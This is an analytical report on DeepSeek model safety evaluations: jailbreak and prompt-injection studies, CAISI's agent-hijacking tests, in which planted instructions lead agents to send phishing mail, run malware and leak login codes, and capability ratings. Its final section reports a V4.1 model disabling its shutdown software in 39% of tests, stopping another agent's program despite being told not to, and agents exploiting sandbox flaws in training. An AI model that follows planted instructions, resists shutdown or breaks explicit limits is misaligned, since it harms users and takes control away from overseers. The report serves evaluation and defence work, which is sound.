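R1 did better than V3 on general requests but much worse in cybersecurity. o3-mini was safer than the four open-weight models on every test, although more than half of the jailbreaks worked on it too. It also fully answered 92.8% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, compared with 96.0% for R1, so its safety results did not come from refusing everything.

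Some of the injection tests used malicious instructions from outside material, which is the closest the study came to testing agent hijacking. R1 failed about 61% of these tests, almost the same share as V3, and o3-mini failed about 44%.

Zhou and colleagues also graded R1's written reasoning separately from its final answers, and found the reasoning less safe on all four tests where they compared the two. For jailbreaks, GPT-4o judged 33.2% of the final answers safe but only 18.9% of the reasoning. In the worst cases, R1 wrote out useful details of a harmful task in its reasoning before recognising the problem and refusing, so the user could already see them. The jailbreak figures need some caution, because an attack success rate of 73.9% should leave 26.1% of final answers safe, not 33.2%, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference.

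In the same study, separate scoring models usually rated R1's answer as more helpful than V3's when both answered a harmful request. When acting as a phisher, R1 scored 2.89 out of 5 for social engineering skill, and V3 scored 2.17. Those scoring models tend to give higher scores to detailed, clearly structured answers, however, and nobody checked whether the advice would work in practice.

Two Chinese groups based their tests on a Chinese government standard for generative AI services. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and V3 for China Unicom in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. China Unicom is a state-owned telecoms company that was also working with DeepSeek to promote AI applications. Their benchmark, CHiSafetyBench, covers discrimination, values, commercial violations, infringement of rights and the security needs of specialised services. Its multiple-choice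 questions test whether a model recognises risky content, and its open questions are ones the model should refuse to answer.

On the multiple-choice questions, R1 scored about 71%, against 84% for V3 and 91% for the best model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B. R1 refused 67.6% of the open questions, compared with 59.8% for V3 and 77.7% for another Qwen1.5 model. It refused only 32% of the open questions on discrimination, but the researchers recorded a harm rate of 0% for R1. They did not state who graded the answers or how many open questions they used, though their percentages imply about 460. All the comparison models were Chinese, and most were much smaller than R1.

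For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English. The team included researchers from Beihang University in Beijing and the 360 AI Security Lab. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers, and people checked a sample of them. For the jailbreak version of the test, people reviewed all of R1's and V3's answers.

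R1 gave unsafe answers to an average of 22.5% of questions asked directly in Chinese and 62.2% of those asked directly in English, across the four categories that the team could grade. Both DeepSeek models were less safe in English, by a reported average of 21.7 percentage points, but nearly all of that increase came from R1. V3 went from 9.3% to only 12.9%, and it was slightly safer in English on commercial misconduct. In DeepSeek's own test in 50 languages, R1 was fairly consistent, so the large gap may depend on the questions or the translation.

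Under jailbreaks, R1's rate of unsafe answers was usually 80–90% in Chinese and 85–95% in English. V3's rate was higher, at 95–100% in most categories.

Ying and colleagues also tested five other Chinese models. On direct questions, Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave unsafe answers 3.6% of the time, while its reasoning model QwQ-32B did so 26.6% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that visible reasoning makes models less safe. The evidence is suggestive, but they tested only two reasoning models and did not test the same model with its reasoning hidden, so they could not separate the effect of visible reasoning from other differences in training.

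### Why the results range from 0% to 100%

The choice of questions explains much of the difference between test results. *Illusory Safety*, a 2025 report by Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, found that the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 refused almost every direct request in a benchmark called StrongREJECT. When Zhou and colleagues sent the same model direct requests, it gave unsafe answers to 54% of the general ones and 78% of those about cyberattacks. Flagrantly harmful requests are easier to recognise than requests that break one company's policy or look like routine security work.

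The 0% and 22.5% figures both come from tests that asked R1 direct questions in Chinese and were based on the same government standard. The graders probably affected these results as much as the questions did. Zhang and colleagues' examples of failure include an R1 answer that suggested ways to bring about age discrimination, yet they report a harm rate of 0% for R1, so their definition of harm must be narrow. Zhou and colleagues were much stricter on most of their tests and counted an answer as safe only if nothing in it would help with the harmful request.

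Answers are harder to grade when software writes the attacks. Murphy and colleagues saw an automated attack turn a harmful request into a nearly harmless one. R1 or another model could answer the new request safely, but the grader still gave the answer a high score for harm. Cisco's human checks may have caught such cases, but Cisco did not explain in its post what the checkers looked for.

Attacks normally raise the unsafe rate, but the size of the increase depends on the attack as well as the model. Zhou and colleagues found V3 easier to jailbreak than R1, as did Ying and colleagues, but DeepSeek found R1 much easier to jailbreak than V3. This disagreement weakens the case that reasoning training makes a model easier to jailbreak in general. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, R1's reasoning identified some disguised requests as harmful and led to safe answers, but in other cases it identified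 the danger and R1 complied anyway. Reasoning may therefore protect a model against some attacks while making it more vulnerable to others.

Results also depend on whether a tester uses the downloaded weights or a hosted service with a filter like DeepSeek's. Cisco's post did not specify how it ran R1, but every attack succeeded, which suggests that there was no such filter. A filter may also explain some of the good result for a comparison model, Tencent's Hunyuan. In Ying and colleagues' study, Hunyuan gave unsafe answers to only 1.9% of the jailbreaks, about half its rate on direct questions, and DeepSeek's filtered service showed the same odd pattern.

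### What later tests confirmed

Later tests supported the main finding, that R1 refuses many direct requests but is easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9% was not far below Cisco's, and in September 2025 a US government evaluation reported 94% for an updated R1 under a common jailbreak. Protect AI's *Assessing the Security of 4 Popular AI Reasoning Models* rated R1 the most vulnerable of the four, with attack success rates above 70% in several categories, and o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet low-risk. Protect AI is another security vendor, but its ranking agrees with the other results. A later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had the same weakness. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that it blocked every direct harmful request, but attacks on it succeeded at least 98% of the time.

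DeepSeek's HarmBench results also support Zhou and colleagues' warning about visible reasoning, since R1 scored better when DeepSeek hid its reasoning from the grader.

Murphy and colleagues reported in February 2025 that the strongest closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune could lose their safeguards. This finding weakens the contrast many early reports drew between a Chinese model with weak safeguards and secure American ones.

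Cisco later found large weaknesses in closed models too. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports its tests of 15 such models, each with 2,006 single-message prompts, about 40 times as many as R1 had faced, and with longer conversations. The attack success rate rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% in conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models had found a similar pattern, with the highest rate, 92.78%, for a model from the French company Mistral. Conley and Chang concluded that a single-message success rate alone may be too little to base a safety decision on. GPT-5.4's 24.7% is still far better than R1's results, so developers do differ, but a company choosing a model also needs to know how it performs over a whole conversation.

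## The US government's DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at the US Department of Commerce, published its own tests of DeepSeek's models. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their data. In a separate test, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. No government agency had published a comprehensive comparison of this kind before, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

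The jailbreak result was not very surprising after Cisco's tests and DeepSeek's own. The hijacking result was more informative because earlier testers had mostly treated R1 as a chatbot rather than as an agent with access to someone's email and files.

### The mandate, the models and the hosting

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models under America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy, which directs it to study frontier models from China and publish its evaluations. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also lists CAISI's wider tasks: assessing the capabilities of US and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. CAISI must also look for security weaknesses and malign foreign influence that could come with using adversaries' AI.

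CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: the original R1, a May 2025 update called R1-0528, and V3.1, a newer general model. It compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI (GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss) and one from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4). Of the 19 benchmarks CAISI used, 13 measured performance, which left about six for security, safeguards and political content. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

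CAISI ran the weights on its own machines instead of using the developers' APIs, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. That can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. In 2026 CAISI again ran a DeepSeek model itself, serving V4 from its own cloud processors, according to NIST. It probably tested the closed models in 2025 the way it did for NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), when it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through their APIs and left the developers' filters on for the security and safeguard tests.

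If CAISI used the same arrangement in 2025, it compared DeepSeek's models without filters to American models with filters, so some of the difference may come from the filters rather than the models' training.

### Agent hijacking

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, explains how CAISI builds hijacking tests. CAISI started from AgentDojo, a public test framework by researchers at ETH Zurich, which gives an agent simulated tools for work such as email, travel booking and banking. The agent receives an ordinary task from its user, and the tester plants an instruction to do something harmful in the data the agent needs for that task. If the agent completes the harmful task, the tester counts it as hijacked.

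This is a fairly firm basis for grading because the grader only has to check whether the agent sent the email, whereas a jailbreak grader has to judge whether a text is harmful enough to count.

CAISI had added three harmful tasks to AgentDojo: running a program from an untrusted address, sending a user's files in bulk to a stranger, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. In the DeepSeek evaluation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials, all in a simulated environment. The overlap suggests that CAISI used a version of the same test, although the announcement doesn't confirm this.

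The announcement also gives the 12-fold ratio without the two averages behind it. Since no rate can exceed 100%, this ratio means that the US average was at most about 8%. The DeepSeek average could in principle have been anything from a few per cent upwards.

Press coverage of the evaluation gives high rates for two individual tasks. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor authentication codes, the one-time codes that protect an account when someone has stolen its password, in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. An agent that hands over security codes that often should not have unsupervised access to a mailbox. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* puts the rate for phishing emails at 48% for V3.1 and zero for the leading US model. These rates cover different tasks and different DeepSeek models, neither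 of which is R1-0528, so they cannot be combined into the missing average. They do show that DeepSeek's hijacking problem is more than a large ratio between two tiny rates.

NIST bases the 12-fold figure on R1-0528, which it calls DeepSeek's "most secure" model, so CAISI chose the comparison most favourable to DeepSeek. V3.1, which DeepSeek released later, was therefore no harder to hijack than R1-0528.

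The gap between the DeepSeek and US agents depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If attempts were independent and each succeeded at the rates for two-factor codes, 37% for the DeepSeek agent and 4% for the US agent, then after ten attempts an attacker would have succeeded at least once 99% of the time against the DeepSeek agent and 34% of the time against the US agent. The difference would shrink from ninefold to threefold, though the US agent would still be much safer. Real attempts are not fully independent. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts at a uniform 57% would have succeeded at least once almost every time. Some of the harmful tasks evidently stayed difficult however often CAISI tried.

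The success rate of hijacking attacks also depends on how new the attacks are, because developers can train a model to resist attacks that are already public. In that January work, the strongest known attack hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. CAISI and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, then wrote attacks specifically for the model, and the best one succeeded in 81%. If CAISI relied on public attacks in the DeepSeek evaluation, the low rates for US models partly reflect training against known attacks, and a skilled attacker would succeed against GPT-5 or Opus 4 more often than those rates indicate.

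A later competition supports both the warning about US models and CAISI's ranking. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each. But success rates varied sharply between models, and attacks that worked on the more secure models tended to work on the less secure ones, but not the reverse. Better attacks would therefore probably have raised the failure rates of all the models in CAISI's evaluation without making DeepSeek's rank as more secure than the US models.

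There is less outside evidence on hijacking than on jailbreaks. The nearest comparison is Zhou and colleagues' injection tests of early 2025, where R1 also did worse than OpenAI's o3-mini, but the gap was much smaller than twelvefold. These results are compatible with the government's, because the tests were simpler and o3-mini is an older model than GPT-5. Still, they are a good reason to treat "12 times" as a finding about one set of tasks and attacks.

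### The jailbreak test

In the jailbreak test, CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, and R1-0528 responded to 94% of them.

Ticong says the requests covered phishing, malware and other restricted uses, and gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the US models. NIST's figure of 94% is one percentage point below the first range, which makes no practical difference. Ticong may be reporting separate subjects or models where NIST reports an average, but she doesn't explain the discrepancy.

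Like Cisco's 100%, the 94% measures how often the model complied with requests, not how useful its answers were. CAISI separated the two more clearly in its 2026 test of GLM-5.2. It used AI models to grade whether an answer complied fully, then measured how much relevant detail the answer contained. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. Ticong calls the DeepSeek models' answers "detailed", which suggests that many did more than just agree to the request, but doesn't establish whether the malware would have run.

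The 8% figure for US models measures resistance to a familiar jailbreaking technique, whereas Cisco's automated search for jailbreaks got past GPT-4o on most requests in January. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are newer and probably more resistant, but a persistent attacker would almost certainly get past them more than 8% of the time.

R1-0528's 94% is easier to believe because earlier the same month DeepSeek had published a similar figure, 85.9%, for the original R1 without its filter. The two tests used different questions and attacks, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the May update made R1 weaker, but it suggests DeepSeek had not fixed the problem.

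### Chinese government narratives

CAISI also tested how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party claims that CAISI judged inaccurate or misleading. The test had 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the US models did.

In a later evaluation that used the same general method, NIST defined the score as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. Ticong gives V3.1's rate as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the US models. The fourfold difference is therefore roughly right for V3.1 in Chinese. In English, its rate was about double that of the US models, a difference of two or three percentage points that a user would notice only after asking many questions about Chinese politics.

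The choice of questions has a large effect on the scores. When CAISI later used an expanded set, R1-0528's responses agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese. NIST warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

Counting talking points may also miss much censorship, because a model can avoid a subject without repeating any of them. The China Media Project (2025) found that V3 gave complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese 52% of the time, and the original R1 30%. R1-0528 gave more "template" replies, short evasive answers that usually read like official statements. Some of those would raise a model's score on CAISI's test, but an answer that changed the subject might not.

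Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that researchers found two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Chinese-language training text is a plausible cause, and would affect any developer that used it. DeepSeek's higher score probably also reflects deliberate training, since the safety standards it published for its own filter require answers to comply with local policies and laws.

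NIST groups censorship with the security weaknesses as a possible risk to developers, consumers and national security. Censorship is a defect in a model that a school or newspaper might use. As Ticong points out, it is in the weights, so moving the model to an American server does not remove it. But testing for censorship measures accuracy and political influence, which have little to do with whether a model will help a criminal or obey a planted instruction. A model could repeat every official line on Taiwan and still refuse to write malware.

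### Performance and cost

V3.1 was the strongest of the DeepSeek models, and the best US model beat it on almost every benchmark. NIST stated that the best US model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity, in relative terms. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, Ticong gives 55% for V3.1 and 63–67% for the US systems, so the best of them solved about 22% more tasks, a difference of 12 percentage points. The gap was much wider on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%. When NIST reviewed Cybench transcripts, it found that GPT-5 had got the answer from the internet three times, which R1 and R1-0528 never did. If those runs were part of this evaluation, they could explain at most 7.5 of the 34 points, since the benchmark has 40 tasks. CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini was 35% cheaper on average than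 V3.1 at a similar level of performance. DeepSeek's list prices were lower, but CAISI counted the full cost of finishing a task, including retries and tool calls. The result depends on matching V3.1 with a small OpenAI model, and Daily Security Review says that CAISI acknowledged the limits of that comparison.

CAISI also measured lower software engineering scores than developers had claimed for their own models. This is weak evidence that the developers exaggerated, because NIST has since said that CAISI's SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably due to differences in instructions, tools and the amount of text a model may produce.

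### "Adversary AI"

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the evaluation as a contest the United States had won. In the announcement, he calls it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", says that "American AI dominates" and describes reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk notes that the administration had itself ordered the comparison. CAISI is not a neutral laboratory either, since the tasks NIST lists for it include representing US interests against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and working for US dominance in international standards.

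The government's stake in the outcome is a conflict of interest, as Cisco's commercial stake in its R1 results was, and a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Plenty of other evidence, including DeepSeek's own paper, supports the jailbreak findings, but less supports the hijacking findings, so the conflict matters more there.

The tests also cannot establish Lutnick's conclusion that foreign AI in general is dangerous, because CAISI evaluated only three models from one Chinese company. Nothing in the security results supports his claim that the weakness "isn't just technical"; they show technical weaknesses that more training could reduce. In 2026, CAISI found that public attacks never succeeded in hijacking GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model.

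Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman from Illinois, told Axios that he hoped the evaluation would win bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, said it confirmed that Chinese models are spreading fast, are easier to subvert and are more likely to push Communist Party narratives.

Kaushik's first two points fairly summarize CAISI's findings on DeepSeek, though not on Chinese models generally. The comparison with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is less apt. US officials' main worry about Huawei was that Beijing could use its equipment to spy. CAISI tested downloaded weights on its own servers, so its results cannot show where DeepSeek's app sends users' data, which also matters for a ban on government devices. The hijacking result does help LaHood's case, because an agent that gives away credentials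 is a risk on a government computer wherever its weights came from.

### What the critics get right

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the fullest attack on the evaluation, Hartford calls it a "political hit piece disguised as science". He discloses that he makes open models without refusals, such as Dolphin, so he has an interest in defending open models.

Hartford's main complaint is that CAISI found no backdoors, spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's weights. He is right that the announcement reports none, but it doesn't allege any either, so he is mostly answering what other people said online after the evaluation came out. He also accuses NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to China, and downloaded weights, which don't send data anywhere. He has a point about the presentation, because NIST lists the nearly 1,000% growth in downloads since January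 2025 alongside national security warnings, and a casual reader could easily conclude that downloading the weights exposes data to Beijing.

Hartford then invites readers to run the weights, monitor their network and watch "exactly zero packets" leave the machine. That is a good test for a chatbot but not for an agent with email and internet access, which sends packets as part of its job and, if hijacked, sends them to the attacker. His list of what CAISI "actually found" covers jailbreaks, political narratives, performance and cost, but omits hijacking, the finding that most undermines his claim that local use is safe.

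Hartford's objection to the choice of reference models is stronger. The only non-Chinese open-weight model CAISI tested was gpt-oss, and he argues that it would have found similar weaknesses in others, such as Llama and Mistral. Cisco's results suggest he is partly right about jailbreaks, since the Llama and Mistral models it tested did about as badly as R1. A wider comparison would not change CAISI's figures for DeepSeek, but it could change the explanation for them, because a weakness common to most open-weight models of the time is not specific to Chinese models.

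The result for gpt-oss would help settle this, because it is the only American model in the evaluation that people can download. The announcement gives only an average of 8% for "U.S. reference models" in the jailbreak test and doesn't name them. If CAISI averaged all four equally, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, which would mean an open-weight model resisted far better than DeepSeek's. If CAISI left gpt-oss out, the 8% covers only closed services. Hartford says gpt-oss-120b is "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figure.

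He would also have liked CAISI to test early American models such as GPT-3. That comparison would help in judging whether DeepSeek was careless or merely a few years behind in safety work, but not in deciding which model a company should have installed in September 2025. His explanation that DeepSeek spent less on safety training is quite likely true, but it doesn't affect that decision either, because the jailbreaks are just as effective whatever the reason.

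Hartford's remaining objections are that CAISI did not test American models for pro-American bias and that outsiders cannot check its private benchmarks. Without the American comparison, the political test can show that DeepSeek's models lean towards Beijing, but not that they are more biased overall. Keeping the benchmark questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. CAISI had published its additions to AgentDojo in January, however, so other researchers could run similar hijacking tests on DeepSeek's models to see whether they found a comparable gap.

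Another objection is that CAISI tested DeepSeek's weights without the filter used in DeepSeek's own service. This does affect the measurements, especially the jailbreak result. *DeepSeek-R1* reports tests in which the filter prevented nearly all of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks, so a comparison of hosted services might have shown little difference between DeepSeek and its American rivals. CAISI's 94% figure therefore applies to people who run the weights elsewhere, not to users of DeepSeek's app.

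The filter would probably have made less difference to hijacking, because it searches for keywords in the user's message, which is harmless in a hijacking. Unless DeepSeek also screens the documents and web pages that an agent reads, its service may be nearly as vulnerable to hijacking as the model weights run without a filter.

Some Chinese developers were already trying to fix safety problems in the model weights. Ticong mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that Huawei produced with Zhejiang University. Huawei says it blocks nearly all common threats and is harder to jailbreak. Changing the weights makes sense for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it also gets the improved refusals.

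Hartford's practical advice is closer to CAISI's than his tone suggests. He tells companies to test any model before using it and to run a second model that screens both prompts and answers. Daily Security Review says that CAISI likewise urged developers to add safeguards at run time and to prefer models that resist manipulation. Screening text is not enough to protect an agent, because a filter may pass a polite email that contains a security code. A company would also need to restrict which files the agent can open and whom it can write to.

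## DeepSeek V4 and V4.1 in 2026

DeepSeek's disclosure did not improve after the safety report it published in Nature. The technical reports for its next two generations of models, V4 and V4.1, have no safety chapter, and their benchmark results do not cover refusals, jailbreaks or agent hijacking. Most of the evidence about these models' safety comes from outsiders. For example, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, found in October 2026 that in 39% of tests where an updated V4.1 model received a shutdown warning, it disabled software meant to shut it down.

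### What DeepSeek published with V4

DeepSeek introduced two open-weight models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026): V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4 Flash, with 284 billion. Both can take in a million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) at once, and much of the report explains how DeepSeek made that practical. The main results table compares V4 Pro with five rival models on 22 benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, long documents and agent tasks but not safety.

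DeepSeek disclosed less about safety training for V4 than it had for R1 in January 2025, when the first R1 paper described a training stage for harmlessness. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and then trained the final model to imitate them, a method called on-policy distillation. DeepSeek lists mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following among the specialists' fields, but does not say whether any specialist learned to refuse harmful requests. Some part of the training must have taught V4 Pro to refuse, because it does so when users make harmful requests directly.

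DeepSeek also changed how it scores answers that simple rules cannot check. R1 was trained with separate reward models, including one for safety, whereas V4 grades its own answers during training using written rubrics. The rubrics may well cover harmlessness, but DeepSeek left them out of its description of the method, so a company planning to deploy V4 cannot learn from that description what the model should refuse.

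DeepSeek may yet publish more. It calls V4 a preview, and R1's safety report came almost eight months after the weights.

### How CAISI measured an eight-month lag

CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but said the model was about eight months behind the US frontier. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, with CAISI's overall rating in the last row.

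| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
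| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the ratings with a simple form of item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who sit an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

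p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI fitted the values of θ and δ that best explained which models had solved which tasks, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

Under this formula, the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI converted ability into points on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where a lead of 400 points usually means ten times the odds. CAISI gives the rounded equivalent, three times the odds for every 200 points.

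GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On any given task, GPT-5.5's odds of success are thus about 14 times V4 Pro's. (CAISI's rounded figure would give between 12 and 13.) If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have about a 60% chance. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio could plausibly be from 11 to 18.

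The difference between whole benchmark scores is smaller. On the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, the scores of 32% and 71% represent about a fivefold difference in odds. This is consistent with the rating, because a benchmark also contains tasks so easy or so hard for both models that even a large change in the odds hardly affects the total score.

CAISI estimated how far V4 Pro lagged behind US models by finding the one closest to it in ability. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The lag is the difference between the two release dates, so it does not mean that DeepSeek needs eight months to catch up.

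V4 Pro's results also varied widely across benchmarks, which a single ability score doesn't show. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience, but scored well below it in cybersecurity, abstract reasoning and PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software tools in another programming language. The cybersecurity score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a sample of the tasks.

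### DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap

*DeepSeek-V4* estimated that V4 Pro's reasoning trailed the best models by three to six months. CAISI thought DeepSeek's published scores implied a smaller gap, because they put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

There is little sign that DeepSeek inflated individual scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. DeepSeek reported 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified and CAISI measured 74%, but CAISI's scores on that benchmark usually run low.

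The choice of benchmarks accounts for more of the disagreement. V4 Pro did worst on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which DeepSeek had reported. CAISI keeps PortBench private and used non-public ARC-AGI-2 questions, so developers could not easily have trained on either. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to well-known public tests, or V4 may be weaker at these skills. CAISI works for a government that wants US models to be ahead, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so its estimate is the more reliable of the two.

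V4 Pro did better on cost than V3.1, which CAISI had found more expensive than a comparable OpenAI model. On five of seven benchmarks, V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model comparable to it in both ability and price. Across all seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### The missing security results

CAISI's page on V4 Pro contains no results for jailbreaks or agent hijacking, the tests that produced the most alarming findings of its 2025 evaluation. CAISI does not explain the omission. Its work therefore does not show whether DeepSeek had fixed the weakness that made R1-0528 agents so easy to hijack. CAISI later included both kinds of test in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

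In May, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* partly filled the gap on jailbreaks. V4 Pro refused every harmful request made directly but almost none when jailbreaks were used. FAR.AI sent its requests through DeepSeek's official API, so the filter that had protected R1 in DeepSeek's own service either does not cover the API or failed against these attacks. A business that pays DeepSeek for access therefore should not assume it is better protected than one that downloads the weights.

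If V4 Pro is about as capable as GPT-5, as the lag estimate suggests, dangerous-capability tests of GPT-5 are a rough guide to what V4 Pro could do once its refusals fail. But the two models could perform similarly on average and still differ greatly in a particular area, such as biology.

### V4.1 and its cybersecurity scores

In September 2026, DeepSeek followed V4 with V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that handles images and text and has 552 billion parameters in its main network. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) again has no safety chapter. Its section on training data describes filters for quality and duplication but none to remove dangerous material. DeepSeek added a short account of agents that exploited flaws in their sandboxes during training.

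The report also includes three cybersecurity benchmarks, which are the closest to a dangerous-capability test in either document. The scores below are the percentages of tasks solved in DeepSeek's comparison.

| Benchmark | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 76.7 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 30.9 | 56.4 | 62.8 | – | 74.3 |
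| ExploitGym | 1.8 | 5.4 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 33.7 |

V4.1 Flash solved more than eight times as many ExploitGym tasks as V4 Flash, and nearly three times as many as the much larger V4 Pro. DeepSeek presented this as a new record for open-source models, though V4.1 Flash leads GLM-5.3 by only 0.3 points on ExploitGym. The company acknowledged that these skills are useful for both attack and defence, and encouraged people to use them responsibly.

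DeepSeek mentions no other safeguard alongside the scores. Anthropic also publishes cyber scores, but it compares them with risk thresholds and describes the filters it applies as a result. DeepSeek gave no threshold and did not report whether V4.1 Flash refuses to help with an attack. Tencent and Moonshot, by contrast, reduced their new models' cyber abilities before release.

### Fangcun's shutdown tests

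On 17 October DeepSeek released an update, V4.1 Flash-1017. Fangcun, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested it with 34 evaluations of whether an agent would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the main results.

Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios where it could commit blackmail or use potentially dangerous tools. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, adds that it matched or came close to leading closed models in several areas. Neither outlet gives scores for these comparisons, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

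In Fangcun's shutdown tests, the model disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time when warned that shutdown was imminent. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown.

The drop to 2% after a single instruction suggests that the model was not trying to preserve itself at all costs. Fangcun's researchers thought the model was too intent on completing its task, writing that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". On that reading, the model treated the shutdown software as another obstacle. This explanation is plausible, but the two percentages alone cannot confirm it.

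A company using the model could easily add the instruction to its standard prompt, but it should not rely on that alone. In a separate long-running task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere with that program. A single incident does not show how often this happens, but it does show that the model does not always follow an explicit prohibition during a long task. Keeping the shutdown software where the agent has no permission to alter it would be a much stronger protection.

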